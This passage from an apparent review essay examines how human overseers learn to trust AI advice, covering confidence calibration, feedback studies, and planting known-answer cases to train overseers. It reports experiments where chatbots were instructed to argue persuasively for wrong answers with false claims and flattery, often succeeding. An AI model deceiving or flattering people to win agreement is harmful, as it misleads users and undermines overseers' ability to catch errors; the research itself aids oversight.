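Yona and colleagues give an AUC range of 0.70 to 0.85 for real language models. If a model is right half the time and its confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, the best cut-off at those AUCs gives an accuracy of 64% to 77%. If the model is right 80% of the time, accepting every answer gives 80% accuracy and the best cut-off gives 80% to 85%. An overseer of such a model has much less to gain from learning the cut-off, and would see far more misleading outcomes while learning it.

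Having only one cue also helped. When an answer turned out to be wrong, participants could only revise their view of the score, whereas people with several weak cues often learn little from being shown the right answers. Participants also had no useful judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's, unlike people in the dating and hiring experiments. They saw the outcome of every answer they rejected, which the overseer at the reference desk does not, and the AI behaved the same way throughout.

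A short malfunction can disrupt this kind of learning. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 invented questions with an AI's answer and confidence. People bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right, then learned whether it was. In normal operation, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so someone using the best rule would have won about 91% of bets. People who saw the AI operate normally throughout won 89%. After the first ten questions, another group saw five wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence. This group won 78% of their bets and staked an average of 5 cents instead of 7, although the AI returned to normal afterwards.

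In a follow-up, people who saw more confident errors won fewer bets. Up to the 40th case, people who saw no such errors won 92% of their bets, those who saw one won 87%, and those who saw nine won 72%. After the 40th case, the group that saw nine improved to 84%. Their caution was still losing them bets at least 20 cases after the fault had gone, although it is sensible to lose trust in an AI that has just made several confident errors, because the fault might be permanent.

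### Fast and slow learning about an aid's reliability

An overseer whose AI shows no confidence scores can still learn how often the AI is right. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students each classified 120 or 160 ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's accuracy changed without warning. In one of these, it dropped from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

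Strickland and colleagues compared eight models of how the students formed these estimates. The best overall assumes that a person keeps two running estimates, one slow and one fast. Each moves a fixed share of the way towards the latest outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The slow rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the condition, and the fast rate between 0.11 and 0.44. A person reports the slow estimate unless it differs from the fast estimate by more than a threshold, which was about 30 points in most conditions. The person then reports the fast estimate, as if they had concluded that something had changed.

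Suppose both estimates are at 80%, the slow rate is 0.03, the fast rate is 0.35 and the threshold is 31 points, which were the average settings in one condition.

| After | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | The person reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 78% | 52% | 26 points | 78% |
| A second error | 75% | 34% | 41 points | 34% |
| A correct answer | 76% | 57% | 19 points | 76% |

This way of learning is useful when an aid breaks down. But an aid with a steady accuracy of 80% makes two or more errors in a row about three times in every 100 cases, so this person would keep losing confidence in an aid that hadn't changed. An estimate with a learning rate of 0.35 is about as stable as the average of the last five outcomes, while one with a rate of 0.03 is about as stable as the average of the last 65. A display of the aid's accuracy over the last few hundred cases would be steadier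 than either, but slower to show a real fault.

Not everyone seemed to learn. Among people whose estimates clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for 4% to 47%, depending on the condition. The 47% came from a condition in which participants had heard that the aid was 90% accurate. Its accuracy dropped only to 70%, for 40 ships, and then recovered, so people who stuck to 90% were right most of the time.

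The aid's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so people could learn how often it failed but not which ships it was likely to get wrong. An overseer who knows only an aid's overall accuracy is in the same position as Ruth with her flat 80%. Li and Steyvers's participants could do better because the AI's confidence varied from answer to answer.

### Feedback that leaves beliefs unchanged

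Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how much feedback changes people's beliefs about an AI. The 240 participants worked with a simulated AI that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. They did ten cases of each kind, in varying order, and chose each time whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

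Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. This showed how firmly they held their first estimate. For example, someone who starts at 70% might hold that belief as firmly as if they had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. After one more error, Bayes' rule would lower their estimate to 7 ÷ 11, or 64%. On average, participants' estimates moved about half as far as the rule required, which in this example would be three points instead of six.

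Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When an estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, the estimate at the start of the next was about three points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was quite different. An overseer who sees an AI do well on one kind of question may therefore trust its answers to another kind too much at first.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that the average combined two kinds of trial. In 67.3% of trials, the estimate did not change after feedback. In the rest, it moved by about 95% of the amount that Bayes' rule required. Larger surprises were more likely to produce a change.

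Leaving out all the unchanged estimates makes the response to feedback look stronger, so the 95% doesn't show that people reason almost perfectly once they pay attention. An unchanged estimate could mean that the feedback had no effect, that the person was tired of answering the same question, or that they were rounding. Someone who thinks in tens would leave 70% unchanged after a right answer, since the correct new value in the example is only 73%. The way people enter their estimates can matter too. Strickland and colleagues describe an older study in which the slider started at the previous answer, which made doing nothing easier than making a small change. In the ship experiments, the slider went back to 50% each time.

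Still, people who never changed an estimate in all 30 trials started out about as inaccurate as the other participants. Their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the beginning and the end, while the others' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The two groups had received equally surprising feedback.

According to the reanalysis, feedback can fail by leaving a belief unchanged, changing it too little, or changing it without changing what the person does. A clear summary of the AI's record might help with an unchanged belief, but it is unlikely to help someone who already has the right belief and doesn't act on it. Sieck and Arkes's first experiment may be an example of the last kind of failure, since right answers changed people's view of their record but not their use of the equation. In the 2026 experiment, people who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer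 more often. Biswas and colleagues did not estimate how often a belief changed while reliance stayed the same.

### Correcting the scores instead of the person

An organisation could also correct the AI's confidence scores so that its overseers don't have to learn to do so themselves. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on both approaches. Participants identified which of three American cities a photo showed, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant's group.

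The 126 people in the first experiment practised on ten photos without feedback. In the second experiment, another 126 people got the right answers during practice and a summary of their own and the AI's accuracy. They were also told whether the AI was overconfident, unconfident or well calibrated. Everyone then judged 30 photos without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the miscalibration: no support, support | Accuracy gained from advice: no support, support |
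|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29%, 76% | 6.5 points, 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | – | 11.9 points, 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26%, 74% | 7.2 points, 8.0 points |

Correct scores raised accuracy by about five points without any training. Support made people much more likely to notice that the scores were wrong, but it raised accuracy by less than a point, and none of these gains was statistically significant. With the overconfident AI, people with support followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. Their trust in the AI's accuracy fell, even though its accuracy was the same in every group. An AI that is right 70% of the time is still slightly more accurate than a person who is right 65% of the time, so learning that a stated 80% really means 70% was a poor reason to stop following its advice.

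The comparison between AIs is stronger than the one between people with and without support, because Li and colleagues assigned people to AIs at random but tested the two support conditions in separate experiments. The support also included only ten cases with right answers, compared with 50 in Li and Steyvers's experiment, and participants had their own opinion of each photo to defend.

Seeing the right answers may also help when people make their own decisions. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions drifted less towards the AI's when they saw the right answers as they worked.

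A program can make the same correction that Li and Steyvers's participants learned to make. A developer would fit *b* and *w* to a set of checked answers and show overseers the corrected scores. Reversed scores would be no harder to correct than the others, because people's expectations about the scores wouldn't affect the fit. The developer would still need checked answers, but could use one set for every overseer and repeat the fitting after an update.

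Unless the original scores were reversed, though, this correction improves only their calibration, as it would for Ines's two probabilities. If an AI's AUC was 0.70 before the correction, it will still be 0.70 afterwards.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report a much larger benefit from well-calibrated scores, but they use "well-calibrated" differently. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working without help got about 26% of puzzles right.

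The AI's confidence label was accurate on eight of the puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles with accurate labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading labels. When the AI gave a right answer with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept their own.

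Fregosi and colleagues call the first set calibrated and the second miscalibrated. By their definition, a confident answer is calibrated only if it is right. But an AI that is calibrated in the usual sense is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and each of those errors would count as miscalibrated here. The contrast between 20 points and 2 therefore comes closer to measuring the value of discrimination, and fitting *b* and *w* would not produce it. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

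To get closer to the 20-point gain, a developer would need a signal that is low specifically when the AI is wrong. The consistency check that Pandey and colleagues tested is one candidate, since it removed most of their model's confident false answers.

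## The chatbot advice experiments: reliance with and without ground truth

The people who learned to correct an AI's confidence scores saw the right answer after every trial. People who ask a chatbot for advice often never find out whether it was right, and the chatbot can also argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments by Cameron Jones and colleagues on how seeing the ground truth (the right answers) affects reliance on such advice.

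### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size is smoother. The students got 49% right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. After each conversation, students answered the question again and then saw the right answer.

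In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. All four were about questions the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The fifth was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the adviser always disagreed with the student's answer. It was right for about half of the students, whatever its record.

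Another 128 students did the same in the second experiment without seeing the right answers. The third experiment repeated the comparison with 420 students, randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. This time, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students ended up with the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

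| Adviser's record | Unsure students: feedback, no feedback | Confident students: feedback, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95%, 90% | 67%, 38% |
| Half right | 80%, 88% | – |
| Always wrong | 61%, 89% | 21%, 48% |

Students followed the always-right adviser far more than the always-wrong one when they received feedback. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% was not significant.

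Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in chatbots starts high and that feedback mostly lowers it. That fits the results for the unsure students, nearly all of whom followed the adviser anyway. But the confident students' results suggest that feedback can also raise reliance. Their reliance on the always-right adviser was 67% with feedback and 38% without, and by a rough calculation that difference is too large to be chance.

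Every student in that 67% gave up a right answer, so feedback protected people from a bad adviser but made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong. Their decision was still reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and these students had just seen the adviser get all four questions right while they confidently got two wrong.

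### Hints and human advisers

Half of the students in the third experiment saw only a single line from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, with no conversation. With feedback, 25% followed these hints when the earlier ones had all been right, and 6% when they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

Conversation was therefore much more persuasive than a bare hint, but a good record helped both. A good record multiplied the odds of persuading someone by about eight in conversation and by about five for hints, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In lens model terms, students had learned how much one cue, the adviser's recommendation, was worth, and they did not need a conversation to learn it.

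The fourth experiment compared AI advisers, now GPT-5, with human ones. The researchers recruited adults online and made some of them advisers, with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. All 263 people who received advice also got feedback, and their adviser's record was either always right or right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser disagreed with an answer they had given confidently, and was right half the time.

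Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the fifth conversation, 90% followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was not significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers gained little from a good record because they often knew too little to explain even a correct answer convincingly.

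The human advisers were less persuasive than the AI, which probably helped the people they advised. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a right answer and 33% of the time when arguing for a wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. If people started out right half the time, they would have been right about 66% of the time after talking to a person and 58% of the time after talking to the AI.

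### Recognising a false argument

In the first experiment, talking to the adviser did not make students more accurate on the fifth question. They were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards. The adviser persuaded 82% of students when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that was not significant. Under those conditions, advice replaces right answers with wrong ones about as often as it corrects wrong ones.

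The design explains part of this. Since the adviser's record no longer predicted whether it was right, students could improve only by judging the argument itself, and four rounds of feedback had not taught them to do that. If the always-wrong adviser had stayed wrong, students could have got every question right by choosing the opposite answer. Students given that adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer. The researchers estimated that about 40%, on average, would have changed their minds anyway because they were unsure.

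A false statement appeared in 94% of conversations where the AI argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7% where it argued for a right one. Noticing a false statement takes knowledge that many of the students lacked, but other differences were easier to see. The AI used mathematics more often when arguing for a right answer, and when arguing for a wrong one it more often began by conceding that the person's view was understandable. Nobody told the participants about these patterns, so the experiments can't show whether such task information would have helped. Participants were also more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it flattered them, though it may sometimes have flattered people because they were already agreeing.

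People who knew something about the question were better at telling true arguments from false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record gave no clue to whether its current advice was right. Among people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, true arguments were only about one point more persuasive than false ones. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. Confidence made people much harder to persuade when they were right, but made little difference when they were wrong.

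Even without feedback, people can sometimes resist a false argument. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students who got no feedback accepted 81% of the adviser's true answers and 48% of its false ones when it argued against their own view. But in the fifth conversation, they followed the always-wrong adviser about as readily as the always-right one. They seem to have needed someone else to confirm that the always-wrong adviser's earlier answers were wrong before they would distrust it.

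Another way to help people judge arguments is to have two AIs debate, each defending a different answer. Jones and colleagues report that the truth had a larger advantage in a 2024 study of debate by Khan and colleagues than in their own experiments. Khan and colleagues also found that when a single AI argued for an assigned answer, more skilful persuaders reduced the truth's advantage.

All these advisers followed instructions to defend an assigned answer, and the participants earned nothing for being right. An AI that errs by accident might be easier to catch, because it doesn't keep defending the error, and people with more at stake might check more carefully.

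### Agreement as a stand-in for truth

Older experiments with simpler advice found that people could learn something about an adviser without feedback. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, that they formed a view of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. Jones and colleagues describe one task in which people guessed the dates of historical events and received an adviser's best guess with a range of years. Someone who knows roughly when an event happened can spot an absurd guess, and a range of several centuries shows that the adviser doesn't know the date.

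A yes-or-no answer gives much less away. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people then judge advisers by how often they agree with them. If a question has two possible answers and the two parties' errors are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here *a* is the person's accuracy and *b* is the adviser's. A person who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser in about 63% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in about 54%. Agreement can therefore distinguish the better adviser in principle, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces a difference of only about eight points in agreement. By the same kind of calculation as for checked answers, a person would need about 80 cases with each adviser to detect the difference in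 accuracy from feedback, and about 540 to detect it from agreement.

People can judge an adviser better by taking their own confidence into account. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer can conclude that an adviser who disagrees is almost certainly wrong, while someone who is only 55% sure learns almost nothing from a disagreement. Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

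In a test of whether people can learn about advisers this way, 46 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, heard from one of four simulated advisers, and could then revise their answer. Over 500 trials, two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60% of the time. In each pair, one adviser was always right when it said it was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Half the participants received feedback.

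Overall, participants gave higher ratings to accurate advisers and to those whose confidence was informative. These preferences did not differ significantly between people with and without feedback, and Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people can learn to recognize both qualities without it. But among the 23 people who received no feedback, neither preference was clearly significant. The advisers also all expressed high confidence equally often. Pescetelli and Yeung cite other studies which found that confident people are more influential whatever their accuracy, so a confident manner can mislead outside such an experiment.

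In Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants decided whether historical events happened before or after a given date. They got advice from two advisers, on 15 questions each, and then chose between them. One adviser was right 80% of the time and the other 59%. Participants who had seen the right answers chose the better adviser 67% of the time, while those who hadn't seen them chose it 45% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

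Participants could hardly have used agreement to identify the better adviser. They were right only 59% of the time, so the rates at which the two advisers agreed with them differed by less than four percentage points, or about half a question in 15. In a longer experiment with dots, where participants were right 71% of the time, they chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time without feedback. The people who know least about a subject, and most need a good adviser, are therefore the least able to find one through agreement.

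### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

Agreement between an overseer and an AI becomes misleading when they tend to make the same errors, because they agree more often but the answers they agree on are less likely to be right. Suppose each is right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of the questions, and 94% of those shared answers are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, but only 80% of their shared answers are right.

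In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their date again. People in an earlier study had judged the first 20 cases confidently, but the majority answer was wrong in six. Everyone worked with a simulated AI that was right on 14 of the 20 cases. Depending on the group, the AI agreed with the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Nobody received feedback.

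In ten further cases, where all the AIs gave the same advice, people relied significantly more on the AI that had always agreed with the majority than on the one that had agreed least. They did so whether the advice was right or wrong. The AI that always agreed had made the same six mistakes as the majority, so it could not have corrected any of them. The AI that agreed least had been right in those six cases and wrong in six others. An overseer with time to look things up could have found every one of the majority's mistakes by checking the 12 cases where this AI disagreed.

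Telling people the AI's accuracy just once changed how they decided whether to rely on it. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the AI had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Those told 80% then relied on it more than those told 50%, and how often the AI had agreed with them earlier had no clear effect. Lu and Yin warn that such a figure may come from too few cases, or from cases unlike those that follow.

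The third experiment was about people who mostly agreed with the AI on questions they were unsure about. Disagreeing with the AI on questions where they felt confident did not make these people rely on it less. An overseer who feels they know too little to judge may therefore ignore such disagreements, which are among the few warning signs they can notice.

Feedback on individual cases may not remove the influence of agreement. Another dots experiment, reported in the 2018 version of Pescetelli and Yeung's paper, varied agreement and accuracy separately. Agreement affected people's trust even when they saw the right answers. When they didn't see them, their stated trust followed agreement and not accuracy, although accuracy still had some effect on how much advice changed their confidence.

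People make the same mistake when two AI sources agree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that such agreement raised reliance even though it carried no information about whether the advice was right. The paper also cites earlier research in which people were as reassured by sources that relied on each other as by separate ones, although the researchers had told them to count only separate ones. An overseer who asks the same chatbot twice, or asks two chatbots built on the same model, may therefore become more confident on the basis of little new evidence.

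### Planting cases with known answers

If nobody can check most of the AI's outputs in time, an organisation can mix in some whose answers it already knows. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. As Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, the security officer then gets a message showing whether they found or missed the planted item. They also get one if they raise an alarm when the machine has planted nothing.

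Without planted items, airport security officers would get almost no feedback on whether they can spot a weapon, because real ones are so rare. People searching for rare things also become less inclined to report them, and planted items make threats more common. Airports also use the results to check individual officers. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), European rules have led many airports to require more training for officers who find too few of the planted items.

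Evidence that the feedback itself improves detection is harder to find. The 2022 paper says only that it could, citing research in which feedback improved motivation and cognitive performance. Officers at the European airport in the study found 88% of the planted items, but that figure doesn't show how many they would have found without feedback. It also doesn't show how well they tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, since an officer who raised an alarm for every bag would find 100%.

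Planted items also differ from real ones. In the same study, 51 officers rated 600 of these images. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe or float at an odd angle, and that 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. The share was 8% when the weapon was in a bag and 65% when it was among loose items in a tray.

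Such flaws can make officers look better than they are. If they found every unrealistic item, their overall detection rate of 88% would mean they found only about 82% of the realistic ones. Officers might also learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. The authors argue that the system still serves its purpose because officers judged about two thirds of the images realistic.

An organisation that plants wrong AI answers for overseers to practise on can produce them most easily by asking a language model to write them. But in the chatbot experiments, models arguing for assigned falsehoods used less mathematics and made more concessions to the other person's view. An overseer who practised on such answers might learn to recognise deliberate deception but miss the AI's ordinary mistakes, which could look quite different. Real errors from the AI's past work are better practice material,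 as long as the organisation replaces them when an update changes the kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

The number of planted errors matters too. Suppose the AI at the reference desk gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and that half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones are evasive. Of the 108 evasive answers, 10 are wrong, or about 9%. If the organisation plants 50 more wrong answers, half of them evasive, 35 of 133 evasive answers are wrong, or about 26%. An overseer who learned from this mixture would still be right to treat an evasive tone as a warning sign, but would overestimate the risk almost threefold. Planting right and wrong answers in their usual proportions would avoid this, but would give the overseer fewer errors to learn from. Otherwise, the organisation should tell the overseer how common errors actually are. Planted right answers also show how often the overseer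 rejects good answers, which nobody at the reference desk normally checks.

Measuring one person's skill takes many planted cases, and Hofer and Schwaninger recommend pooling results over time before judging an individual. If an overseer catches 88% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points takes about 160 planted errors. An overseer who reviews 100 answers a day, including two planted errors, would need 80 working days to see that many.

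Planted cases also have to come from questions that somebody could answer. At a reference desk, these may mostly be about well-documented subjects, where an overseer is more likely to know enough to notice a mistake. A good score on them is weaker evidence that the overseer would notice mistakes on obscure questions, and the chatbot experiments suggest that people who know little about a question are as easily persuaded of a wrong answer as of a right one.
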